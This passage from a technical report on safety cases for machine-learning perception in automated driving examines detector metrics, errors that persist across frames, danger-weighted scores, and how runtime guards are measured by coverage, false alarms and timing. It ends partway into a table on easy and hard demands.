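IoU does not distinguish errors by direction or kind. A box 41% too large in each dimension has an IoU of 0.5, and so does a box of the right size shifted by 18% of its width and height. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two predicted boxes for a truck ahead, one too near and one too far away, with the same IoU. The box that is too far away could make the vehicle brake too late.

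The limit can be harsh for small objects. If a traffic light fills a square of 10 by 10 pixels and the predicted box is off by 2 pixels in each direction, the IoU is 0.47. With a limit of 0.5, the test records both a missed light and a false report, even though the vehicle would have detected the light. Similar errors are common with people. Bloomfield and colleagues cite an analysis of detector errors in which most false reports of a person were misplaced or duplicate boxes around a real one.

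Mean average precision (mAP) adds more layers of averaging. On COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, testers calculate average precision at ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, take the mean, and then average over 80 kinds of object. If average precision for traffic lights fell by 0.4, the overall score would fall by only 0.005. A designer may reasonably start with mAP when choosing a general-purpose detector, but it is among the detector scores least directly related to a claim about red lights.

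### Twenty chances to see one light

At 20 images a second, the detector has 20 chances to detect a light that is in view for one second. With a recall of 0.87, it misses a light in 13% of the images that contain one. The chance that it misses the light in all 20 images depends on how those misses are distributed across encounters.

If misses are independent, the chance of missing a light in all 20 images is 0.13²⁰, or about 2 in 10¹⁸. But the detector might always miss 2% of lights, perhaps because a tree partly hides them or their housing has an unfamiliar shape, and find the rest in about 89% of images. Recall would still be 0.87, but the vehicle would miss about 2% of lights altogether. If the detector finds each light either in every image or in none, the vehicle misses 13% of them.

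The allowance derived earlier was one missed light in 20,000 approaches. If misses were independent from one image to the next, this detector would meet the allowance after five images, or a quarter of a second. If 2% of lights were invisible to it, its miss rate would be 400 times the allowance. No score calculated from pooled images can distinguish these two cases.

The 13% figure is an upper limit on the share of missed encounters if every approach contributes 20 images and all of them come early enough to matter. Test drives don't meet these conditions, because waiting at the line adds many close-range images. If 87% of a test set came from within 30 metres, a detector that detected every light inside that distance and none beyond it would have a recall of 0.87. At 50 km/h, with the one-second delay assumed earlier, it would fail on every approach, because the vehicle must start to respond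 about 34 metres out.

Engineers do assume that detections are independent from one image to the next. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) makes this assumption, sets the probability of detection in one image equal to recall, and derives the number of images needed for the first detection. At a recall of 0.87, the average would be 1.15 images. The assumption suits one real type of failure, which *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) defines as a sharp drop in the detector's score in one image between two images with good scores. These brief drops hardly matter in an approach lasting several seconds.

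Other failures last because detection depends mostly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings, and because similar inputs tend to produce similar errors, as Motro and Ghosh (2019) explain in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*. They studied trackers, which link detections over time into the path of one object. In their example, a detector loses a distant black car for three steps after following it for some time. If the tracker treats misses as independent, each with a probability of 5%, its estimate of the probability that the car exists falls from 0.999 to 0.11. If it allows for the car being temporarily "not detectable", the estimate stays at 0.875. Allowing for persistent errors improved tracking with all three detectors they tried, which is decent evidence that the errors persist.

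### The lost pedestrians of MOT16

The Adelard report reproduces the results of four trackers on MOT16, a public benchmark of street videos with 759 labelled pedestrian tracks. Each track follows one person through a video. The tracks contain 182,326 individual appearances, or about 240 images per person. A track counts as "mostly lost" if the tracker followed the person for less than 20% of the time they were in view.

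| Tracker | Appearances missed | Tracks mostly lost |
|---|---|---|
| Customized Multi-Person Tracker | 47.6% | 39.9% |
| Non-uniform hypergraph tracker | 44.8% | 36.9% |
| Person of Interest | 25.0% | 19.0% |
| LMPR | 24.4% | 21.9% |

The last of these has a recall of 0.756 and a precision of 0.946. If its misses were independent, it would follow a typical person in about 180 of 240 images, give or take a dozen, and almost no tracks would be mostly lost. In fact, 21.9% of tracks were mostly lost, or about 166 people. If those tracks were of average length, they would account for at least 70% of all the tracker's misses. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that a detector may miss the same objects in image after image, which casts doubt on any claimed gain from looking repeatedly.

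The data are limited as evidence about red lights because they concern pedestrians, some filmed by fixed cameras, and include errors by the tracking software as well as the detector. A person counted as mostly lost may also have been detected in enough images for a vehicle to react. But the figures in all four rows are so far from what independence would produce that the assumption fails despite these limits.

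One of Adelard's example claims does not account for this problem. The claim is that a tracking system identifies 80% of pedestrians who are visible for at least one second, and the evidence given is that Person of Interest "lost" 19% of them over 20 consecutive images. The 19% is the mostly-lost figure, which is based on the share of each person's time in view that was tracked, not on a run of 20 images. Someone tracked for only the last quarter of their time in view would not count as mostly lost, but the vehicle could have hit them before tracking began.

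Vehicle data show the same pattern. Kaul and colleagues describe a car in the vehicle's own lane that the perception system BEVFusion failed to match for about 16 seconds, or some 160 images. The system's recall for cars on that dataset was 0.56, so if misses were independent, a run that long would occur less than once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. Both vehicles had slowed to a stop, so the view presumably changed very little, and Motro and Ghosh would expect an error to persist in those conditions. In another recording, the system missed the car ahead in 38 successive labelled images, or about 19 seconds. Some of these misses may be position errors, because Kaul and colleagues count an object as missed when the nearest available prediction is more than 2 metres from its centre.

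### Counting approaches instead

To support the missed-light claim, testers need to know the share of approaches in which the sensor gives no timely report. They can measure this from the same recordings they use to calculate recall. They have to group the images by approach, mark the last point at which the vehicle could still respond at its actual speed, and check what the sensor had reported by then.

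Testers also have to decide beforehand what counts as a miss. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) covers whether they count errors per image or per track, and whether they tolerate one missed image in the middle of a track. It also covers delay. Testers should time each detection from when it reached the software that plans the vehicle's behaviour, because using the time the camera took the image leaves computing time out of the results.

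The number of consecutive misses that is dangerous depends on that software. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case with a stopped car ahead. The tracker drops the car after nine consecutive misses, and another five lead to a crash, so the dangerous event is a run of 14 misses. If misses were independent, a detector with a recall of 0.87 would miss every image in a given run of 14 about four times in 10¹³. The paper more cautiously treats any single miss in the region ahead of the vehicle as hazardous. Salay and colleagues connect single misses to runs by building their dangerous error sequences from single-image patterns, such as a missed vehicle within 20 metres. A tester who records the length of every run of misses, and the distances at which it began and ended, can check the detector against any sequence the hazard analysis identifies.

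The sample should be counted in approaches, which makes it much smaller. To support a limit of one missed light in 20,000 at the 98.3% confidence used earlier, the vehicle needs about 80,000 approaches without a miss. At one red light every two miles, that is roughly 160,000 miles. A company with a test fleet could drive that far, but not the 16 million miles needed for misread colours.

Even approaches may not be independent, though. If the vehicle passes the same 40 lights 2,000 times each, the test covers many kinds of weather and traffic but only 40 lights. A detector that can't see a certain type of housing would pass if none of the 40 had it, and the 80,000 successes would be almost no evidence of how it would perform in the next town. To support a claim about a whole city, the test has to sample the city's lights as well as different days.

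### Scores weighted by danger

Several groups have tried to improve detector scoring by giving more weight to errors that could hurt someone. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) describes one such metric, first presented at a conference in 2020. It starts from standard scores for detection and tracking, with a stricter test of fit for nearby objects. It then predicts where everything will be over slightly more than the vehicle's braking time. If an undetected object comes closer than a safe distance, the metric multiplies the score by a factor set by the worst likely collision, from 0.9 for almost no effect to 0 for a probable death. Another factor lowers the score when detection is slow, and reaches 0 once there is no time left to brake.

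In one scene from KITTI, a collection of real road recordings, the detector found five of nine objects and made no false detections. Its precision was 100% and its recall 56%, but its safety score was 0 because one of the missed objects was a cyclist. The researchers had raised the speeds in the scene to create a risk of collision. The safety score can also rank detectors differently from mAP. Across the KITTI recordings, Faster R-CNN scored higher than YOLOv3 on mAP (0.64 to 0.51) but slightly lower on safety (0.46 to 0.48).

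A successor from the same university covers lane detection as well. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, give each object a criticality *c* between 0 and 1. For another vehicle on a collision course, *c* is close to 1 if the collision is a second away and close to 0 if it is four seconds away. Near misses and vehicles behind have similar rules, and a pedestrian within about 5 or 6 metres gets the full value. Injury statistics supply a severity between 0 and 1, and the product of severity and criticality is the object's weight *w*. The object score is

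*S* = 1 − (16*w*₀ + 4*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ) / (16*c*₀ + 4*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ)

The factors of 16 and 4 are meant to make the worst misses dominate the score. If the detector misses one object with a criticality of 1 and a severity of 0.9, and nothing else nearby is critical, the score is 0.1 however many harmless objects it found. Another formula combines the object score with the lane score and gives a result much closer to the lower of the two. An object score of 0.04 with perfect lane detection gives only about 0.16, before a final adjustment for cases such as a missed object in the detected lane.

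The researchers tested EPSM on 4,995 images from 159 simulated accidents. As one car approached a collision with another that it hadn't detected, the object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, as it should, while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. But the researchers used statistical models instead of real detectors and set them up to produce dangerous misses. The test shows that the score responds to such misses, but it doesn't measure how often a real detector makes them.

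The verbal grades for these scores deserve some suspicion. A score between 0.4 and 0.6 was "good" in the 2020 metric and is "bad" in EPSM, although both describe it as a low probability of minor injuries.

*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) suggests that deciding which objects are critical is itself error-prone. It tested several common rules on labelled pedestrians in simulated traffic. Time to collision identified 3% of the critical pedestrians, the safe-distance rules behind the older metric identified 28%, and a new rule designed for pedestrians identified 45%. EPSM uses time to collision but doesn't rely on it for pedestrians, so the 3% doesn't measure EPSM's performance. A model trained on the labels did far better, with a recall of 0.94 over all road users,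 but the researchers chose its threshold to maximise F1 on the test data, which inflates the result. The labels also come from the researchers' own definitions of "critical", because no standard definition exists.

The best evidence that weighting helps comes from Liao and colleagues. Their score rewards boxes that fully cover the real object as seen from the vehicle and don't place it too far away. In simulated driving, its correlation with the collision rate was 0.925, compared with 0.699 for mAP. They also trained a driving model to give more weight to the near side of each object. Its collision rate fell by almost 30%, from 0.111% to 0.078%, while its standard detection score dropped slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5. An engineer selecting models by the standard score would have rejected the one with the lower collision rate. The result for the trained model comes from recorded drives, in which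 other road users can't react to the model's actions, so it still needs a closed-loop test.

Kaul and colleagues come closest to the unit that a safety case needs, because they score each error over its whole duration. They score a missed object by the hardest braking it would have required at any moment. For a phantom, they multiply the average braking by its duration to get the loss of speed. One phantom about 20 metres ahead lasted 19 seconds and would have slowed the vehicle by 7.2 metres per second, though the braking needed at any instant was moderate. This measure can rank systems in the opposite order to precision. On one dataset, CenterPoint produced more phantom cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239) but a third less unnecessary braking, because its phantoms were shorter or milder.

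Their results also show how much these scores depend on the filter that selects dangerous errors. Their filter checks only whether a collision is physically possible and has no map of the lanes. It let through 98% of missed objects, and about 90% of the missed cars that it then rated critical were off the vehicle's path. The researchers recommend using the scores to find failures worth a closer look, not to certify safety.

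None of the weighted scores is a probability, so an engineer can't use one in the crash-rate product that links the detector to the hazard. A correlation of 0.925 helps in choosing between two detectors but doesn't show how often either will miss a light. The scores also cover only perception, although Volk and colleagues point out that prediction and planning matter equally. Neither metric from their group accounts for a guard, so a missed cyclist brings the score to 0 even if a separate laser scanner would have stopped the vehicle. A red light read as green doesn't affect the score, because EPSM covers only lanes and objects that the vehicle might hit.

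## Measuring how well a guard works

A guard outputs yes or no for each image or moment, so testers can score it much as they score a detector. They first have to decide what counts as a correct alarm. A guard can check for inputs unlike the training data, sensor errors, or danger to the vehicle, and it may do well on one of these but badly on another.

### Unusual, wrong or dangerous

Four approaches to a red light show how the targets come apart:

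| What happens | Unusual input? | Sensor error? | Danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow covers the street, and the detector reports red from 90 metres | Yes | No | No |
| On a clear day, the detector misses the light all the way to the line | No | Yes | Yes |
| On a clear day, the detector misses a light that applies only to another lane | No | Yes | No |
| A lorry hides the light until the vehicle is 25 metres from the line, and the detector then reports red at once | No | No | Yes |

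In the last case the detector works correctly, but the light comes into view when the vehicle is already within its stopping distance of about 34 metres. A perfect guard against unusual inputs would raise one alarm in these four approaches, on the snowy street, even though nothing is wrong there.

Researchers call the search for unusual inputs out-of-distribution detection. It is popular partly because it's easy to test. Testers take ordinary photographs, add some that show unfamiliar objects or artificial fog, and count how many of the additions the guard rejects. They don't need to check whether the sensor got any of them wrong. Ferreira and colleagues say such a guard should notice, for example, an overturned truck, or a dog when the network has no category for dogs. But they report that most of these guards gave many false alarms and missed many failures when testers judged them on the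 network's actual errors, because unfamiliar images and errors often don't coincide.

Training a guard to predict how much the sensor's performance suffers brings it closer to the vehicle's needs. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, describe such a guard for a road-sign classifier. They add haze and blur to sign images at many strengths and measure the classifier's accuracy at each combination. Above 70% accuracy the vehicle drives normally, between 40% and 70% it limits its speed, and below 40% it stops or hands over to a person. The guard is a second network that learns to predict which of these bands an image belongs to. The design is sensible for gradual degradation and ties each alarm to a response, but it can't identify the individual errors that a classifier with 90% accuracy still makes. A real safety case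 would also have to derive the two accuracy limits from a hazard analysis.

A guard can also try to predict danger directly. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, point out that a car may mistake a horse-drawn carriage for a truck and still keep a safe distance. Their main example is an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centreline of a runway while taxiing and must stay within 5 metres of it. The guard uses the network's recent outputs, the conditions and the aircraft's recent distance from the line to forecast a range of distances for the next three seconds. It can then raise an alarm if the pessimistic end of that range reaches the limit. In many of their simulations, the aircraft steadily followed an imaginary line more than 5 metres to one side, which is the kind of lasting error that matters most.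 But the forecast needs a trustworthy measurement of the aircraft's distance from the real line, and nobody has an equivalent measurement for the colour of a traffic light.

### Coverage, false alarms and chance

Coverage, called recall for detectors, is the probability that the guard raises an alarm, given that the sensor has made an error. The false alarm rate is the probability that the guard raises an alarm, given that the sensor is right.

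Suppose the sensor is wrong on 20 of 1,000 images, and the guard has a coverage of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The guard catches 18 of the 20 errors but also rejects 49 of the 980 correct outputs, so 49 of its 67 alarms, or 73%, are false. A safety case should therefore state whether it uses the share of correct outputs that are rejected (5%) or the share of alarms that are false (73%).

"Coverage" also has an unrelated meaning in research on classifiers that can decline to answer, where it is the share of inputs the system accepts. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) uses it this way in a medical setting. A guard that rejected everything would have 100% coverage in this report's sense and 0% in the other. The paper also warns against judging a guard by its accuracy on the accepted cases. About 70% of the paper's test cases belong to the mildest grade, so a system that refused to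 judge any of the rarer grades would look very accurate but be of little use to the patients who most need a diagnosis.

Coverage means little without the false alarm rate. A guard that raised an alarm on a random 40% of images would catch 40% of the sensor's errors and reject 40% of its correct outputs. A guard does better than chance only if its coverage exceeds its false alarm rate, and several published guards only narrowly meet this condition.

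### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Coverage treats all errors alike. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that can take consequences into account. They start with two totals for what happens after the sensor processes an image. The safety return *S* adds up how safe the system is from then until the end of the run. The mission return *M* adds up how much useful work it does. Testers work out both totals for the sensor alone and for the sensor with its guard, and they work out *S* for an imaginary sensor that is always right. They then average over *n* test images:

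Safety gain = (1/*n*) Σ [*S*(sensor with guard) − *S*(sensor alone)]

Residual hazard = (1/*n*) Σ [*S*(perfect sensor) − *S*(sensor with guard)]

Availability cost = (1/*n*) Σ [*M*(sensor alone) − *M*(sensor with guard)]

Adding the first two measures cancels the guard's term and leaves the hazard of the sensor alone, so the sum must be the same for every guard tested with that sensor on the same data. Safety gain can be negative because an alarm can make things worse.

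In practice nobody can compute the returns exactly, so testers substitute something simpler. The simplest choice counts every error alike. Set *S* to 0 when the sensor is wrong and the guard is silent, and to 1 otherwise. Set *M* to 0 when the sensor is right and the guard raises an alarm, and to 1 otherwise. If the sensor is wrong on a share *e* of the images, the measures become:

Safety gain = *e* × coverage

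Residual hazard = *e* × (1 − coverage)

Availability cost = (1 − *e*) × false alarm rate

For the guard in the example above, the three measures are 0.018, 0.002 and 0.049. Dividing the first by *e* gives the coverage, and dividing the last by 1 − *e* gives the false alarm rate. With these simple returns, the three measures add no information to coverage, the false alarm rate and the sensor's error rate. They have an advantage only when *S* and *M* reflect real consequences.

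### The experiments of 2022

Guerin and colleagues tried the measures on three problems and scored each guard in two ways. They built the guards to demonstrate the measures, and the guards are now dated, but the experiments still show clearly how much the choice of returns matters.

The first problem was image classification, using a small network that classified 79% of its test images correctly. The researchers altered the brightness of those images and compared two guards that reject images with unusual features. One guard used features from the classifier, and the other used features from an auto-encoder, a separate network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. The auto-encoder guard was much better at finding images with altered brightness. Measured against the classifier's errors, it had a safety gain of 0.184, a residual hazard of 0.140 and an availability cost of 0.304,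 which gives a coverage of 57% and a false alarm rate of 45%. The guard that used the classifier's features scored 0.074, 0.251 and 0.154 on the same three measures. Its coverage and false alarm rate were both about 23%, so it was no better at finding errors than random alarms.

The second problem used a simulated car with a pedestrian detector. In each run, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and the car braked if the detector placed a person inside a danger zone ahead. The guard raised an alarm if the image had too little contrast, as in fog, or if the detector's bounding boxes changed implausibly from one image to the next. The researchers ran the simulation 53 times, for up to 220 time steps each, with 12 kinds of image fault such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels.

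| Judged on | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors, image by image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents, run by run | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The guard looks good by the first method, because it caught 76% of the detector's errors and rejected only about 9% of the correct images. By the second method, it prevented half the accidents but reduced driving by 80%. These figures are consistent with eight accidents in the 53 runs without the guard, and with the guard preventing four of them.

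The availability cost rose because any alarm stopped the car and ended the run. A single early false alarm therefore lost all the remaining steps, whereas the first method would have counted one bad image. The safety gain fell because the first method gave equal weight to every detector error, including the many that could not have led to a collision. The result is worse than the researchers' comments suggest. A guard that stopped the car at the start of a randomly chosen half of the runs would also have prevented half the accidents on average, with an availability cost of at most 0.5.

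Two simplifications affect these figures in opposite directions. The simulated car stopped instantly, which made late alarms look more useful than they would be on a road. It also never resumed driving after a false alarm, as a real car could. Eight accidents is also a small sample. Still, the test shows that a guard's score per image isn't a substitute for measuring its effect on a journey.

In the third problem, a drone has lost track of its position over a city and must land. A network labels each part of a camera image as road, building, tree and so on, and software proposes landing zones that appear to contain no road or building. The guard re-examines each zone at full resolution and rejects it if it finds a forbidden area. If no zone passes, the drone cuts its motors and opens a parachute where it is. The test set contained 70 photographs and five altered versions of each, 420 images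 in all. The guard's safety gain was 0.805 and its residual hazard 0.195 when measured by the unsafe zones it rejected, but 0.108 and 0.212 when measured by the safety of the place where the drone would finally land.

Part of that fall is a change of scale, because the first pair adds up to 1 and the second to only 0.32. A fair comparison uses the share of the hazard removed, which was about 80% in the first case and 34% in the second. The rest of the fall comes from false alarms, which the first method ignores. When the guard rejects a safe zone, the drone may have no other, and the parachute may bring it down on a road, so false alarms here are a safety problem as well as a nuisance.

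*Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022), an earlier study of the same drone, shows how comparing recall can mislead someone choosing between guards. On images with shifted pixels, the simplest guard caught 70% of the unsafe zones and rejected 14% of the safe ones. A more cautious combination of three methods caught 82% but rejected 27%. An engineer who compared only recall would choose the combination, but its safety gain was 0.053, compared with 0.134 for the simplest guard. This pattern was common but not universal. On images with altered brightness, one of the more cautious guards had the highest safety gain.

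### Three guards on a runway camera

Dario and colleagues applied the measures to a newer problem in April 2026, that of finding the runway in a camera image during landing. Their detector was YOLOv5-n, a small and fast member of the YOLO family, which they trained further on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. They placed three guards in series, one for each class of threat they distinguish:

- The operating-conditions guard checks the aircraft's position and attitude against a standard landing approach, for instance that it is at most 3 nautical miles out and banked by no more than 10 degrees.
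- The unusual-image guard measures brightness, saturation, the amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are), and rejects an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
- The model-output guard stores the ranges of internal values that accompanied correct detections in training, and rejects detections whose values fall outside them.

The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of them. This figure doesn't quite match the paper's recall of 0.781, which implies an error rate of at least 21.9% because every image shows exactly one runway. The last two columns below follow from the published measures.

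| Guard | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Coverage | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| Unusual images | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Model outputs | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

Together the guards rejected about half the images that caused errors, at an availability cost of about 0.3. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the guards complement each other, and the guards did catch largely different errors. But only the model-output guard was clearly better than random alarms at finding errors, and the unusual-image guard was barely better. The three guards together rejected two images in five, yet the detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they all accepted, compared with 20.2% of all images.

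Besides finding errors, the operating-conditions guard detects when an aircraft is outside the approach for which engineers tested the detector. The safety case has no evidence about how the detector performs there, so an alarm is justified even if the detector happens to be right. The same argument applies to unusual images. This argument supports the claim that the system operates only in conditions where its evidence applies, and a safety case should make that claim separately from any claim about coverage of errors.

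A further test used five kinds of image corruption (brightness, two sorts of blur, fog and noise) at three strengths. The unusual-image guard now had very high safety gains. Under the strongest noise it removed the entire hazard of 0.816, but only by rejecting every image, as it did in five of the 15 conditions. That is the right response to heavy noise, but under mild fog the guard rejected 40% of all images and still missed 63% of the errors. Under medium frosted blur it caught only 16% of the errors.

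The model-output guard did badly where it was needed most. Under the strongest noise, it caught 6% of the errors and rejected 46% of the correct outputs, which is far worse than chance. Dario and colleagues attribute its weakness on corrupted images to its dependence on the detector, which the corruption also disturbs. Missed runways are probably a simpler contributing cause, because the guard examines the values behind each box the detector draws and has nothing to examine when noise hides the runway and the detector draws no box. Similarly, a guard on the red-light vehicle that checks only reported lights can't catch a missed one, which is a strong reason for using a map.

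The study scores every image separately, so it doesn't measure performance over a whole landing. A false alarm rate of 39% per image could mean that the guards reject every image in 39% of landings and none in the others, or that they interrupt every landing several times. The pilots' workload and the number of aborted approaches would be very different in these two cases. The study concludes that the availability is too low for safety-critical systems.

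### A guard that hardly ever speaks up

It is easy to build a guard that barely reduces availability, since one that never raises an alarm doesn't reduce it at all. The guard in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* comes close to this. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a situation can partly belong to a category. The software learned ten typical situations from road images labelled with weather, scene and time of day, along with a rule for each situation on whether the car detector is reliable there. One of the two unreliable situations is a dark, low-contrast city street on a clear night. People can read and question these rules, which is an advantage in a safety case, and engineers can use them to exclude conditions from the operational design domain.

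As a guard the method did much less well. The paper compares it with several other classifiers and with a guard that raises alarms at random:

| Guard | Gain, any missed object | Cost | Gain, hazardous misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.431 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy logic | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.032 |

According to the abstract, the fuzzy guard increased safety more than other guards did while maintaining availability. It did lose the least availability in both tests, but it also had the smallest safety gain and caught none of the hazardous misses. The paper attributes the small gain to limited room for improvement, because the detector was already working in conditions where it is reliable. That is hard to accept when the detector missed something in about 40% of the images. The explanation is more plausible for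 hazardous misses, since the data contained only about a dozen.

The published figures also fail the consistency check described earlier. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every guard, but for missed objects the totals range from 0.40 to 0.47. Either the guards were tested on different data or the figures contain a mistake, so small differences between guards are not worth interpreting. A reviewer can run this check in a minute on any table that reports both measures.

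### Confidence scores as guards

The simplest guard raises an alarm whenever the sensor's own confidence score falls below a threshold. The remaining error rate and remaining accuracy rate, introduced earlier as detector scores, apply directly to this guard because they measure how often the network gives wrong and right answers with confidence above the threshold.

In *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* (2021), for example, a network classified 82% of ordinary test images correctly. A threshold accepted about 80% of the images, and the network was right on 90% of those. The remaining accuracy rate is therefore 72% (90% of 80%), and the remaining error rate is 8%. Since the network was wrong on 18% of all images, the threshold caught 10 of those 18 percentage points, a coverage of about 56%. It also rejected 10 of the 82 points that were correct,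 a false alarm rate of about 12%. The threshold did much better than chance and better than any of the runway guards, although the task was easier. A looser threshold accepted 97% of the images, but the network was right on only 83% of those.

With the simple returns, the remaining error rate equals the residual hazard, and the remaining accuracy rate equals the network's accuracy minus the availability cost. Both are fractions of all inputs, as *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) states. The error rate on accepted images alone is 10% here, so a safety case that uses the 8% remaining error rate instead will understate how often an accepted answer is wrong.

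A threshold that works for one network may not work for another. The score is a by-product of training, and its scale depends on the network's design, its training data and how long it trained. Suppose, with invented figures, that most of a network's wrong answers score near 0.6 and most of its right ones score above 0.9. A threshold of 0.8 separates them well. After retraining, the network makes fewer mistakes but gives most of the remaining ones a score of 0.85, so a guard that still uses the old threshold misses most of them. Guerin and colleagues say that their measures hold only for a particular sensor in particular conditions, and they doubt that anyone can evaluate a guard independently of these.

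Calibration gives a threshold of 0.9 a similar meaning for different networks. A network's scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that 90% of its answers with a score of 0.9 are right. Engineers can calibrate scores after training, for example by temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. But calibration holds only for data like those used to set it, and fog or a new city can undo it without any visible sign. For a yes-or-no classifier, temperature scaling also leaves the images in the same order of confidence, so it changes where the threshold should be but does not improve the guard's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

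An object detector has an additional problem because it scores only the boxes it draws, so a light it misses has no score to fall below the threshold. A confidence guard on the red-light vehicle could therefore flag a doubtful "green", which the map can't do, but it would need another signal to detect a missed light.

### Alarms that come too late

A correct alarm is useful only if it leaves enough time for the recovery action to work. The scores for the runway guards, the fuzzy guard and the confidence threshold do not account for when the alarm is raised, so an alarm a metre before the line would count as a success.

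Some researchers report timing. *SEVI* (2026), which studies software that learns by trial and error in the real world, reports when its guard first detects an unsafe run, as a fraction of the run's length, and how long the computation takes. This makes guards comparable, but a safety case needs the time of the alarm relative to the last chance to recover. An alarm 40% of the way through may be early enough in one run and too late in another. The last chance to recover is easy to identify in an example from *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024), where an aircraft's controller must decide in time whether to land or abort as it approaches a runway.

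Sharifi and colleagues chose their three-second forecast because a person needs at least that long to take control of a vehicle at 30 miles per hour. This is a sound starting point, but the warning must also allow time for the manoeuvre, because a person alerted three seconds before the limit takes over just as the vehicle reaches it. A vehicle travelling at 14 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared takes another 2.8 seconds to stop. With a human in the loop, the red-light vehicle would therefore need an alarm almost six seconds, or about 62 metres, before the line.

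The delay a guard adds also matters. In the drone study by Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, guards that only re-examined landing zones added between 0.5 and 3.3 seconds per image. Those that also ran the network ten times on each zone, to measure how much its outputs varied, hardly changed the result but added between 24 and 47 seconds, which may be too long for a drone that can't hold its position.

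Waiting for confirmation is a less obvious source of delay. If the map guard raised an alarm every time the detector lost a light for one image, the vehicle would keep slowing down needlessly. Suppose the guard instead waits for ten images in a row without a light. At 20 images a second that takes half a second, or 7 metres at 50 km/h, so the guard must start counting at least 41 metres from the line instead of 34. The map lets it start at 100 metres, which is ample at this speed but too late at 100 km/h, where stopping alone takes about 105 metres.

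Testers can include timing in coverage by counting approaches, as they would for the detector. When the detector fails on an approach, they count the error as caught only if an alarm came while the recovery action could still stop the vehicle. One such alarm makes the approach a success, even if twenty others came too late. Testers should also compute the false alarm rate per approach, as the share of approaches with no sensor failure where the guard still intervened.

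Finding enough failures to count is difficult. The derivation for the red-light vehicle requires a coverage of 99% for missed lights, with a 1.7% chance of being wrong. To support this, testers need about 405 independent missed lights, and the guard must catch every one in time. If the detector really misses only one light in 20,000, they would have to drive about 16 million miles to collect that many, and a better detector would require even more driving.

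Testers can get around this by creating failures, for instance by deleting the detector's reports of a light from a recording and checking whether the guard responds. This tests the guard's logic and speed well, and it can supply 405 cases in an afternoon. It is weaker evidence of coverage on the road, because the tester chooses when the detector fails. Real misses may be most common where the guard is also weak, for example at a recently rebuilt junction where the lights have unfamiliar housings and the map is out of date.

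## Calculating the failure rate of a sensor and guard together

A guard can prevent harm only on demands where the sensor fails, and it can cause harm on the others. The chance of an unsafe failure on one demand is therefore:

P(unsafe failure) = P(sensor fails) × P(guard or recovery fails, given that the sensor fails) + P(sensor is right) × P(guard causes an unsafe failure, given that the sensor is right)

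This calculation follows from the rules of probability, so it holds for any sensor and guard. Engineers introduce errors when they use figures from other circumstances for the "given that" probabilities.

After a sensor failure, the vehicle is unprotected if the guard misses the failure, or if it raises an alarm but the recovery action doesn't work. If the guard detects 94% of sensor failures and the recovery action fails after 2% of correct alarms, the vehicle is unprotected in 6% + (94% × 2%), or about 7.9%, of sensor failures. Braking trials on a dry track could easily underestimate that 2%, because whatever made the sensor fail may also affect the brakes. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a slippery road that impairs a vehicle's steering and also keeps the fail-safe from slowing it in time. In some runs of the model in *Stochastic Modeling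 of Road Hazards on Intersections*, the driving software has a failure rate of 0.001 after a perception failure, but only 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ after a timely detection. These rates are assumptions, not measurements, but if they are roughly right, using either lower rate throughout would understate the risk after a perception failure at least a hundredfold.

The guard can also cause failures. In the Vitória study, the software discarded every detection that was far from a mapped light. If such a map lacks a new light, the software will discard a correct detection of red, and the guard will raise no alarm because the map shows no light there. False alarms also add to the total. If the guard raises one on 5% of the demands that the sensor gets right, and one in a thousand of these alarms leads to dangerous braking, that adds about 0.5 unsafe failures per 10,000 demands.

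### Easy and hard demands

Suppose the sensor fails on 1% of demands, and the guard would overlook an error on 1% of demands. Multiplying the two rates gives one double failure in 10,000 demands. This figure is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning the guard is no more likely to fail when the sensor fails than at other times.

Now let 95% of demands be easy and 5% hard, with the two components failing independently within each class:

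| Demands | Share | Sensor fails | Guard fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0025% |
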